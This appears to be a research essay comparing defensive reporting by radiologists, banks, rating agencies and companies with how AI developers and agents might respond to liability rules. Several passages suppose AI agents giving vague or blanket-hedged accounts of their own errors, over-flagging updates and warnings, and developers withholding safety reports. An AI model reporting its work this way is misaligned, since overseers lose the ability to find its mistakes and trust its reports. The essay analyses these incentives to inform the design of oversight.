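### Hedging offers radiologists little protection

McCoubrie says there is evidence that hedging does not protect radiologists from liability. He cites a 2019 article by Mezrich that offers radiologists tips on minimising their malpractice risk, so this is probably closer to legal advice than to a measured effect. But hedging could plausibly fail to protect them, because a vague report can itself be the basis of a claim. Communication failures are a common cause of lawsuits in radiology, and McCoubrie reports that most of those claims arise because the radiologist did not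 emphasise that a finding was urgent or unexpected.

Doctors may reduce their legal risk more by investigating further than by writing cautiously. Katz cites a study of hospital doctors in which those who spent about $39,000 per hospital stay had a 0.3% annual risk of a claim, compared with 1.5% for those who spent about $20,000. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison supports this view if the extra spending caused part of the difference.

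Under malpractice law, a radiologist who obscures a tumour in vague language can be liable for the resulting delay in treatment, so radiologists who hedge for legal protection may be mistaken. But under a rule that forbids only false statements, an AI developer would face no penalty for a report that was vague but true, so hedging would protect the developer.

Some radiologists also protect themselves by flagging too much. McCoubrie describes a defensive radiologist who marks every abnormality, alerts several people and recommends further tests, just in case. This contributes to alert fatigue, in which readers start to ignore warnings.

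### How far the comparison applies

Malpractice law is generally based on negligence, so doctors who can show they took reasonable care should not be liable. A long record or a negative test is evidence of care, so this kind of assurance can be worthwhile for the doctor even if it does nothing for the patient. Under a strict rule, where care is no defence, a developer would have less reason to produce records purely for a court, but silence would still be safe. A strict rule could therefore produce less assurance and more avoidance than malpractice law does.

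Evidence on the effects of stricter medical liability is thin. In 2002, China's Supreme People's Court shifted the burden of proof in malpractice cases from patients to hospitals. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* reports that some hospitals responded with defensive medicine, but without measuring the effect. Antoci and colleagues note that stricter negligence standards could increase defensive medicine while reducing negligence, and that researchers disagree about whether society would gain overall.

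A developer also knows more about its risk than a doctor does. Most doctors are rarely sued, so their fears depend heavily on stories about colleagues. In the Turkish survey, 16% had been involved in a malpractice lawsuit, while 78% knew a colleague who had. A developer whose system writes millions of reports can measure how often they are wrong and estimate what each error will cost. It is therefore less likely to overreact to a mild penalty, but it would respond more fully to a severe one. Developers facing very different penalties would probably behave differently, whereas doctors in the safest and riskiest states report behaving almost alike.

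Greater accuracy might not make reports less defensive. In the model by Antoci and colleagues, safer treatment can raise the share of injured patients who sue while the share of defensive doctors stays the same. They cite anaesthesia, where the death rate fell almost tenfold but US claims over deaths barely declined. If an overseer checked a fixed share of reports, however, a more accurate AI system would face fewer penalties, and its developer would have less reason to make it hedge.

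Finally, each radiologist decides how much to hedge. The range from 20% to 55% at one hospital frustrates referrers, but it lets them learn whose caution to take seriously, and a hospital can ask a second radiologist to look at an evasive report. A developer's decision about how much its system should hedge affects every report the system writes. Copies of the system would probably hedge in the same way, so a second opinion from another copy would be of little use.

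## What happened when banks and rating agencies faced heavier penalties for their reports?

Medical researchers have measured the extra tests doctors order far more closely than the wording of their reports. Reports are easier to study in finance, because outsiders can count them or compare them with later events. Banks tell the authorities which customers may be laundering money, and credit rating agencies tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay. Investigators and investors act on these judgements although they can't check most of them, much as an overseer acts on an AI agent's reports.

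The United States raised the penalties for both banks and rating agencies, but for different mistakes. Banks are fined for an omission, failing to report money laundering. Rating agencies risk a lawsuit when they give a good rating to a borrower who then defaults, which is closer to a penalty for a false statement.

### Why banks report suspicions

American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, but launderers avoid this by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. So since 1996, banks have also filed suspicious activity reports, using their own judgement about what to report. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers can't learn a simple way to avoid attention. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which passes them to investigators.

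Banks can be fined heavily for failing to report suspicious activity. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) lists fines of $50 million for AmSouth Bank and $25 million for Riggs Bank. But a bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer, even a prominent one like former presidential candidate Bob Dole, whom one report wrongly named. A rule against false statements would instead penalize banks for mistaken reports but not for missing ones.

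### The "crying wolf" model

Takáts, an economist then at Princeton, worked out what a bank would do as the fine for missed laundering grew. His model follows a single transaction through five steps:

1. The transaction is either laundering or legitimate, and neither the bank nor the government knows which.
2. The bank can pay to examine it. If it does, it gets a signal, suspicious or unsuspicious, which is usually right.
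3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
4. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The government never learns how strongly the bank suspected a customer, because a short form can't convey everything a branch knows about them. Nobody can reconstruct the bank's suspicion afterwards either, so the government can't penalise a bank for reporting something it thought harmless.

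Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal of whether a transaction is laundering is right 90% of the time. It finds 180 transactions suspicious, of which 90 are laundering, and 10 of the other 820 are laundering too. In the model, the government investigates harder where it expects more laundering. Suppose its chance of uncovering the truth about a transaction equals the share of laundering it expects in that transaction's group, suspicious or not.

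| What the bank reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Chance of uncovering a reported case | Laundering cases proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 10 |
| The 180 suspicious transactions | 50% | 50% | 45 |
| All 1,000 transactions | 10% | 10% | 10 |

If the bank reports everything, the government knows no more than if the bank had reported nothing, and it proves the same 10 cases. Takáts ranks this outcome below having no fines, because the bank has also paid to examine and report every transaction.

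A bank would report a transaction it considered harmless if

β · I · F > c

Here β is the probability that the transaction is laundering, given the bank's signal, I is the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing a report. In the example, an unsuspicious transaction has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and if it is, the government has a 1.2% chance of finding out without a report. The bank would therefore pay about one fine for every 6,700 such transactions it left unreported. If a report costs $100, the bank reports everything once the fine exceeds about $670,000.

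A very small fine doesn't work either. If examining a transaction costs the bank $10, doing so isn't worthwhile until the fine reaches about $26,000. Between that fine and the point at which fines become too large, the bank examines every transaction and reports only the suspicious ones. As fines increase, the number of proven cases therefore rises and then falls back to where it started. Takáts calls this the information Laffer curve, after the curve that shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate increases.

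In the model, the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government puts more effort into investigating more serious crimes, so the bank is already more likely to be fined for a missed case. If the harm in the example rose by half, the highest fine that still worked would fall by a third, to about $450,000. Lawmakers alarmed by a crime, however, are more likely to raise the fine.

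The other is that no fine works if reporting is too cheap compared with examining. Suppose a report costs $1 instead of $100, while an examination still costs $10. It would then take a fine of about $9,300 to make the bank examine transactions, but any fine above $6,700 would make it report everything.

### Did American banks cry wolf?

American figures from the period fit the model. Fines and restitution for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's own fines for neglected reporting grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of suspicious activity reports filed annually by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered barely changed. FinCEN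 officials complained in 2005 that financial institutions increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

This evidence is suggestive, but it consists of a few annual totals from one country. The prosecution figures include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out someone caught through a bank's report but prosecuted mainly for drug trafficking. Investigators may also have shifted their attention to terrorism after September 2001. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers his proposals as suggestions for debate.

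The number of reports has kept increasing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.3 million reports for fiscal 2022, 4.6 million for 2023, 4.7 million for 2024 and 4.8 million for 2025, compared with fewer than 700,000 in 2004. A larger financial system would produce more reports even if no bank filed defensively. But penalties are still severe, at over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

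These reports are still useful, whereas in the model's extreme case they would be worthless. Criminal investigators at the US tax authority searched FinCEN's data in 94% of their cases in 2025. About 1,400 users answered a FinCEN survey, and 91% of those who searched the data found it valuable. FinCEN warns, however, that low response rates may limit what the survey can show.

Investigators mostly use the reports after they already have a suspect. Only 11.7% of the tax investigators' new cases began with a report from a bank or other business. The FBI's figures for five of its programmes link about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, roughly 0.4% of the total, to people it was investigating. Other agencies use the reports too, and some reports may become useful years later. Still, the system seems to work better for looking up known suspects than for finding new ones. Takáts's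 model leaves out this use, because the government in it can't search old reports for a name.

American regulators now accept part of his diagnosis. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-laundering programmes and acknowledged that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction (National Law Review, *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*). In July, its director told Congress that the agency wanted to reduce low-value reporting (National Law Review, *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance*). The rules were still only proposed in October, when Haque (2026) reported a debate over whether they would make supervision smarter or weaker (*Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*).

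### Lower fines and a charge for each report

Takáts's first remedy is to lower the fines. His second is a safe harbour, a legal provision that shields a statement from liability if stated conditions are met. In his version, supervisors would promise banks with good reporting records not to fine them for a certain period.

He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report they file. Although the government wants the information, each weak report makes the strong ones harder to find, and a fee would make banks take that into account. In the example where a report costs only $1, adding a $1 fee would be enough to make fines work again, at any level between about $9,400 and $13,400. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, so that banks would still have a reason to file selectively without paying more overall.

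### Fewer and better reports in the Netherlands

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares anti-money-laundering policy in the United States and Europe. Both had moved from fixed reporting rules to a risk-based system, in which banks judge what to report, partly to reduce overreporting. In most countries, banks instead filed more reports, of lower quality, because they feared sanctions for failing to report. Dutch banks, unlike American ones, filed fewer reports, and the quality improved.

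The published version, *How to Dodge Drowning in Data?*, attributes the difference to legal institutions and culture. Americans tend to enforce such rules through litigation and harsh penalties, while Dutch authorities and companies rely more on informal cooperation. A Dutch bank that made an honest misjudgement could presumably expect milder treatment, so it had less reason to file a report just to protect itself.

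With so few countries to compare, other national differences might explain the result. The result may also have been temporary. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, later wrote that the number of unusual transactions reported by banks had "risen sharply". Banks had been working harder to comply with the law, and the central bank's powers had expanded. This suggests that cooperation may restrain defensive reporting only while banks expect the cooperation to continue.

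Unger and van Waarden also doubted that the United States could simply lower its fines, since its legal system traditionally depends on harsh sanctions. They thought courts might eventually turn a system based on judgement back into one based on fixed rules, which judges would create case by case.

### How the Dodd-Frank Act raised rating agencies' liability

A credit rating agency grades a borrower's debt on a scale with AAA at the top. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and those rated BB+ or lower are "speculative". In 2007 and 2008, borrowers defaulted on many complex mortgage-related products that the agencies had rated highly. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act.

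Until then, agencies had successfully argued in court that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. To win, an investor had to prove that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate, much the same test that protects American newspapers when they write about public figures. Under the new law, an investor need only show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. The Act also removed ratings from a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, and allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a whole class of securities if its ratings proved inaccurate.

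This is still milder than a strict rule, because an agency that investigates properly has a defence. In practice, though, the penalties are one-sided, because an investor may sue over a high rating on a bond that defaults, while hardly anyone sues over a low rating on a bond that pays in full.

### The week the ratings disappeared

One provision of Dodd-Frank had an effect before any court could apply it. A company that sells securities to the public must file offering documents with the SEC, and experts who agree to be named in those documents can be liable for misstatements. An older rule exempted rating agencies from this liability until Dodd-Frank abolished the exemption from 22 July 2010.

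Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, responded by withdrawing their ratings from the public offering documents for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans. The SEC required certain sellers of these bonds to disclose ratings in those documents, and they could not do so without the agencies' consent. A $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by Ford car loans was reportedly pulled, according to the Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

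The SEC relented on the day the exemption ended, when Cross (2010) announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that issuers could leave ratings out of their documents for six months. Ford's sale then went ahead. In November the agencies were still refusing, and the SEC's staff extended the relief "pending further notice". The staff explained in *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (SEC, 2010) that issuers could not otherwise make registered offerings of these securities.

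The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected in 2011 that the relief undermined Congress's intent to make the agencies liable. The relief was still in force in January 2022, when ten organisations and individuals used Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit No-Action Letter* (2022) to ask the SEC to end it.

The agencies still rated these securities but kept their ratings out of the document that would have made them liable as experts. Fitch, for example, published a report on the Ford bonds before the sale. Investors therefore lost little information about the Ford deal, but they did not get the legal protection that Congress had provided.

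The refusal mattered less for ordinary corporate bonds. Cross noted that different disclosure rules applied to them and expected little effect on that market. Studying corporate bonds therefore gives researchers a better chance to see how the rest of the Act affected the ratings themselves.

### Did corporate bond ratings become worse?

More liability might lead agencies to investigate borrowers more carefully, or to lower their grades regardless of what they find, since a low grade is rarely punished. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested both possibilities on 26,625 rating announcements for the bonds of American non-financial companies. The announcements date from January 2006 to May 2012, with 18,606 made before the Act passed and 8,019 after.

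Dimitrov and colleagues found that the odds of a speculative grade were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before it, for companies with similar profits, debts, size and share-price volatility. They compared similar companies because finances were recovering from the recession, which raised the average grade from BB+ to BBB−.

They also counted "false warnings", meaning speculative grades on bonds that did not default within a year. The adjusted odds of one were 1.84 times higher after the Act. Most risky bonds survive any given year, so this measure can count a correct speculative grade as wrong, but the finding held when the researchers allowed two years for a default. The sample could not show a fall in missed defaults, the main benefit tougher liability might bring, because even before the Act no bond in the sample had defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating.

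If investors learn something new from a downgrade, the bond's price should fall. Dimitrov and colleagues found that the average fall around a downgrade shrank from 1.02% before the Act to 0.65% after it. The companies' share prices also fell less, by 2.46% before the Act and 1.25% after it, though that change was only weakly significant. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

The effects were concentrated in industries where Fitch, the main rival of the two largest agencies, had a small share of the market. Earlier research by Becker and Milbourn had suggested that those two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, protect their reputations more carefully in such industries. In the quarter of the sample with the lowest Fitch share, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold, compared with a rise of 35% elsewhere.

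This caution may harm companies even when investors recognize it. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (2022) finds that low-rated firms, which had good reason to fear a further downgrade, reduced their borrowing and investment after the Act compared with similar unrated firms.

### The financial crisis as a rival explanation

The crisis had badly damaged the agencies' reputations before Congress acted, so they might have become more cautious without any new law. Dimitrov and colleagues found that their results on ratings and false warnings held when they controlled for economic growth, market returns and expected profits. They also found that the pattern across industries grew stronger as the bill moved closer to becoming law.

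Agencies also gave lower ratings and more false warnings after the 2001 recession, years before Dodd-Frank, so the overall shift towards lower grades is weak evidence about liability. But the change after 2001 was no larger in industries where Fitch was weak, and share prices did not react less to downgrades. The differences between industries are therefore stronger evidence, though not conclusive. An agency recovering from a disaster would probably be most careful where its reputation was worth most, with or without a new law.

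Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *The Rules of the Rating Game*, treated the crisis as a separate period. They studied about 6,600 rating changes between 2003 and 2014, and compared the years after the Act with the years before December 2007. They also included bonds issued by financial firms, which are harder to rate because the firms' risks are opaque and can change quickly.

| Study and type of bond | "Before" period | Average price fall at a downgrade, before | After Dodd-Frank |
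|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrov and colleagues, non-financial | January 2006 to July 2010 | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Jankowitsch and colleagues, non-financial | January 2003 to November 2007 | 0.70% | 1.10% |
| Jankowitsch and colleagues, financial | January 2003 to November 2007 | 0.45% | 0.24% |

For non-financial bonds, the two studies reach opposite results, probably in large part because of the crisis. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that prices reacted most strongly to rating changes during the crisis, which takes up more than half of the earlier study's "before" period. Ratings in almost any calmer period would look less informative by comparison. The sample used by Jankowitsch and colleagues also covers two more years after the Act.

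For financial bonds, downgrades became less informative even compared with the years before the crisis. The published version, *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* (2023), uses several measures of complexity and likewise finds that ratings became more informative after the Act, except for complex assets.

Liability may not explain all of the improvement. Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove rules that made banks and other investors depend on ratings. Those rules had made high ratings valuable in themselves, which gave rating agencies a reason to inflate them. The price data can't separate the effect of removing the rules from that of the threat of lawsuits.

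Signs of defensive behaviour still appear in the later study. Markets anticipated upgrades more often after the Act, which suggests that agencies waited longer to issue them. This fits a penalty that applies only to optimistic ratings.

A weak market reaction may also mean that investors trust ratings less, even if the ratings are good. Jankowitsch and colleagues describe work by deHaan (2017), who compared corporate ratings with defaults. He found that ratings became more accurate after the crisis, even as sophisticated lenders relied on them less in loan contracts. It looks doubtful that Dodd-Frank made corporate ratings less informative in general, but there is better evidence that it failed to help with complex assets.

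### Floods, false alarms and refusals from AI systems

If a rule penalised AI developers for what their systems left out, "crying wolf" would probably be a bigger problem than it is in banking. Takáts reports that a compliance officer takes half an hour to three hours to complete a suspicious activity report. An AI agent can write a warning in seconds, while checking whether it is justified may take much more computing. In the model, no fine produces selective reports when reporting is so much easier than investigating.

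Some of the model's assumptions fit AI less well. An agent can attach a probability to each of a thousand warnings, which would let an overseer read the most serious ones first. That helps only if the agent reports the probabilities honestly, and a developer who could be fined for understating a danger would have a reason to train the agent to rate everything as serious. But a developer can also keep the agent's records and rerun the agent on the same evidence. An overseer with access to both the records and the agent might be able to tell which warnings the agent had treated as important, whereas nobody can check a bank clerk's suspicion from three years ago in this way.

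The American archive suggests that AI warnings would have some use even in very large numbers. After an incident, an overseer could search them for the name of a server or script, as investigators search the archive for the name of a suspect. But the warnings would be a poor way to predict an incident.

A rule that punished only false statements would have the opposite effect. At a high penalty ratio, the bank in the example would file none of its 180 reports, because half of them would be wrong. Similarly, an agent that is 50% sure it has found an intruder would not state the suspicion as a fact.

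Credit ratings are a closer match for reports on whether something is safe. Suppose an AI agent reviews 100 software updates, five of which are faulty. With balanced incentives, it flags ten updates and catches four of the faults. If the developer fears punishment for wrongly approving an update, the agent might flag 40 and catch all five. The overseer would delay 35 sound updates instead of six to catch one more fault. That might be worthwhile for software that controls a power station, but not for a calendar app. A strict rule would formally punish false alarms as well as false reassurance. But a faulty update eventually causes trouble that people notice, while someone has to test a wrongly flagged update to discover that it was sound.

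The later rating studies suggest that the effect of heavier penalties would depend on what an agent is reporting. Penalties might improve reports on routine facts that the agent can check easily, such as whether a backup finished. They are less likely to improve reports on the cause of an unfamiliar failure or a model's account of its own reasoning, where checking takes a lot of work and the result may remain uncertain.

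Developers might also copy the agencies' refusal of July 2010. Suppose a regulator requires the AI system itself to write a safety report before each release, and makes the developer liable for any error in it. A few large developers could refuse to submit the reports but keep sharing the same findings informally. The regulator would then have to block every release or drop the requirement. The SEC faced a similar choice when only a few issuers were selling asset-backed securities to the public, and it suspended the requirement the same day. An AI regulator would be under more pressure if hospitals and power companies were waiting for the next release.

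## When does a caveat stop informing its reader?

The rating agencies protected themselves in 2010 by keeping their ratings out of a legal document. If a rule excuses false statements that carry a warning, an AI developer could publish every report and still protect itself by attaching the same caveat to each one ("this analysis may contain errors"). Adding the caveat takes almost no effort, but because it is the same on every report, it doesn't help readers find the errors.

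If all 1,000 reports in the penalty-ratio example are answered, 76 are false, and 40 of those are among the 100 that the system is least sure of. If only these 100 carry a caveat, 40% of the flagged reports are false, compared with 4% of the rest. An overseer with time to check 100 reports can check the flagged ones and find 40 of the 76 falsehoods. If all 1,000 carry the caveat, the overseer has to pick 100 at random and finds about 8 of the falsehoods.

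| Reports that carry the caveat | False among flagged reports | False among the rest | Falsehoods found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 weakest | 40% | 4% | 40 |
| All 400 below 95% confidence | 17.5% | 1% | 18 |
| All 1,000 | 7.6% | – | 8 |
| 100 chosen at random | 7.6% | 7.6% | 8 |

Statisticians measure the strength of such a signal with a likelihood ratio, which here is the share of false reports that carry the caveat divided by the share of true reports that do. When only the weakest 100 reports carry the caveat, it appears on 53% of the false reports and 6.5% of the true ones, a ratio of about 8. Seeing the caveat therefore raises the odds that a report is false from about 1:12 to 2:3. When every report carries the caveat, the ratio is 1 and seeing it doesn't change the odds, however alarming the wording.

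A well-placed caveat can also be more useful to the overseer than silence. An overseer who discards the 40 false reports and keeps the rest gets a total value of 780, before subtracting anything for the effort of checking, compared with 720 at λ = 4, when the system withheld the weakest 100 reports. If every report carries a caveat, the same hundred checks bring the total to only about 650.

A developer fined only for falsehoods without a caveat would pay 36 fines if it added caveats to 100 reports, 6 if it added them to 400, and none if it added them to every report. Since there is no penalty for extra caveats, the developer would add them to every report. A newcomer may still learn from a universal caveat that the system makes mistakes, but no reader can use it to tell which reports to check.

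### The growth of company reports

Lawmakers have long required businesses to give people warnings and other information. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argue that such requirements mostly fail. They blame the politics behind the laws, the incentives of those who must disclose and, above all, readers' limited ability to use the information. Ben-Shahar (2014), in a post about their book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that this goes too far, because disclosure does seem to work in many situations.

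Company reports provide evidence for both sides. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analyses 75,991 10-Ks, the annual reports that companies listed in the United States file with the SEC. From 1996 to 2013, the median length rose from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. Repetition grew faster, with the number of words in sentences that appeared more than once rising from about 800 to almost 3,300 in the median report. Boilerplate (sentences with stock phrases that companies everywhere use) tripled, as did text carried over from the previous year. References to particular people, places, dates and amounts became rarer for a given length of text.

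Dyer and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies wrote more because they feared lawsuits. The trends remained when they controlled for each company's litigation risk, size and complexity. They sorted the text into 150 topics, and three accounted for virtually all the growth: the valuation of assets, internal financial controls and risk factors. Each grew sharply when new disclosure rules took effect. Companies to which a rule was less relevant still wrote more, often boilerplate. A rule that required every AI report to discuss its own limitations could have the same result, since a system would have to write something even when there was no particular uncertainty to report.

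These measures describe the text but not how useful it is, so Dyer and colleagues don't claim that the changes were bad for investors. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding. Repeating a sentence may help someone who reads only one part of a report.

However, some evidence suggests that investors miss useful information in these reports. According to BloombergQuint's *10-K Company Filings Are Actually Worth Reading*, economists from Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago found that changes in the wording from one year to the next strongly predicted how a company's shares later performed. Yet share prices barely reacted when the reports came out.

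### A safe harbour for "meaningful" warnings

American securities law treats some caveats as worthless. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts. One way to qualify is to label the statement as a forecast and add "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important reasons why the results might differ. Courts generally hold that boilerplate, such as a warning that all business involves risk, does not meet this test.

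Warnings also have to be updated as events change the risks. In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed partly because the company's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. In a 2015 case against Harman International, another appeals court held that a warning is not meaningful if it is misleading in light of what has already happened. By that standard, an AI agent that had just deleted 3,000 records could not protect itself by warning that clean-up scripts "may occasionally affect data".

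The safe harbour therefore gives companies a reason to write specific warnings, but it doesn't limit how many they write. A company need not have predicted the exact problem that made its forecast fail, as long as it named important risks, so its lawyers can reasonably advise it to name as many as possible. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said in 2013 that legal advice was at least partly responsible for the growth of risk warnings, and that companies might find it difficult or unwise to cut them back much.

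Her explanation is compatible with the finding that litigation risk did not explain the trend. Dyer and colleagues could test whether companies at greater risk of being sued wrote more, but that test would miss caution shared by all companies' lawyers.

The safe harbour also covers only forecasts, so it would not apply to most of an AI agent's reports about its own work, which concern the past.

### Investors do react to specific risks

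Since 2005, the SEC has required companies to describe their most significant risks in a separate section of the 10-K. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, found that this section was more than boilerplate. Companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them and gave more space to the kinds they were most exposed to. The information was also reflected in the companies' market value and in measures of how risky their shares were, which suggests that investors used it.

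Updates to risk disclosures can be particularly informative. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* finds that when companies updated their risk factors between annual reports, their shares did significantly worse around the filing date than other companies' shares. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* finds that investors tended to be less uncertain about how risky a company was when its individual risk factors had changed more. Tracking individual risks also revealed more than counting words did.

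Specific wording also seems to make a caveat more informative. Dyer and colleagues cite Hope and others (2016), who found that more specific risk disclosures led to larger market reactions and helped analysts assess risk better.

All this evidence indicates that disclosure can work. A warning that appears in some companies' reports and not others, or this year and not last year, can have a likelihood ratio well above 1, even among pages of boilerplate. Large investors can pay analysts and use software to find such a warning, but a small team that oversees an AI agent may not have time to search for one.

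### Why doctors dismiss safety alerts

An alert interrupts its reader, so it is harder to overlook than a sentence on page 90. Many hospitals use prescribing software that warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug interactions, but doctors dismiss, or override, most of these warnings. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, gives override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 such alerts. Studies going back about twenty years have found similar rates.

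A high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless. As *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, an alert may repeat an earlier one, or the doctor may have a good reason to go ahead. The first of these reviews describes a large medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode all of them would have been right 92% of the time but would have missed about four significant alerts per admission. An overseer who ignored a universal caveat on the thousand reports would be right about as often but would accept 76 false reports.

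Alert fatigue from many false alarms can make clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss true warnings as well, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which clinicians' acceptance rate fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. If those falls compound, five more alerts would reduce the acceptance rate to about a sixth of what it was. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. Busy wards may have both more alerts and more tired nurses, so this doesn't show that the alerts caused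 the difference.

The medical centre withdrew its system and redesigned it with more selective criteria. Alerts fell by 75% and clinicians accepted the new system more readily, although neither result shows that patients became safer. Other hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, or requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding the most serious ones. Some have used software that learns which alerts each doctor usually ignores and stops showing them. So far, the evidence that these methods are practical comes from studies at single hospitals. Software that learns from past overrides would be risky for someone overseeing an AI, because they might have ignored a hundred false warnings about intruders and still need to see the next one.

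### How people react when an AI system sounds unsure

Small differences in wording can strongly affect whether people trust an AI system's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
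| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

All the listed percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 ratings, and the gap between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" may not mean much. The result for "I'm not 100% sure" is harder to dismiss. Almost nobody relied on an answer that began this way, though a speaker who is 99% sure can truthfully say it. If the agent in the database incident used this phrase about its clean-up script, it might satisfy a rule against false statements, but the engineers would probably disregard their best lead.

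In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such phrases help people make better decisions. They gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. For some of these participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), while others saw an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

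Participants who saw the AI system's answers without hedges answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8% and reduced agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People who never saw the system's answers got 74.2% right, so the first-person hedges mostly offset the harm from the system's poor answers.

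The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants given first-person hedges were about as accurate on questions without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%). The hedges seem to have made participants, who could look up the answers themselves, warier of the system in general.

General wariness is more useful when a system is wrong half the time than when it is usually right. Among participants who saw first-person hedges, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.0% when a wrong answer was hedged, and fell from 92.2% to 89.2% when a correct answer was. If these effects held elsewhere, hedging every answer would help only if the system was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Hedging all of the thousand reports, 7.6% of which are false, would lower readers' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. These estimates are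 imprecise and come from an exploratory analysis. Readers who saw a hedge every day might also stop reacting to it.

A few participants suspected a defensive motive. One thought the system expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Kim and colleagues warn that people who see hedges this way may not become more careful.

### Hedges in the right place

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when hedges do point to mistakes. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI system picks it out from 24 similar ones. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of this task and asked whether they would accept the system's choice, which was right only 36% of the time. In most versions, participants couldn't see the board.

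| What participants saw | Accepted correct choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| The system's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same description, with hedges only on wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| The same description, with hedges based on the system's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% |

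The system's original messages were often vague, and sometimes just repeated the person's description. Participants who had only these messages could not tell right choices from wrong ones. A precise description of the chosen piece helped considerably and did not make them reject correct choices more often, presumably because they could compare it with the original request. An overseer loses the same chance to catch a mistake when an agent reports that "some records became unavailable" without naming the records or the script.

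Adding hedges to about half of the wrong choices helped more, but the researchers could do this only because they knew which choices were wrong. When they based the hedges on the system's own stated uncertainty, 69% of the hedged choices were wrong, barely above the 64% error rate for all choices, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Correct choices that received one of these hedges were accepted 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same choices without it.

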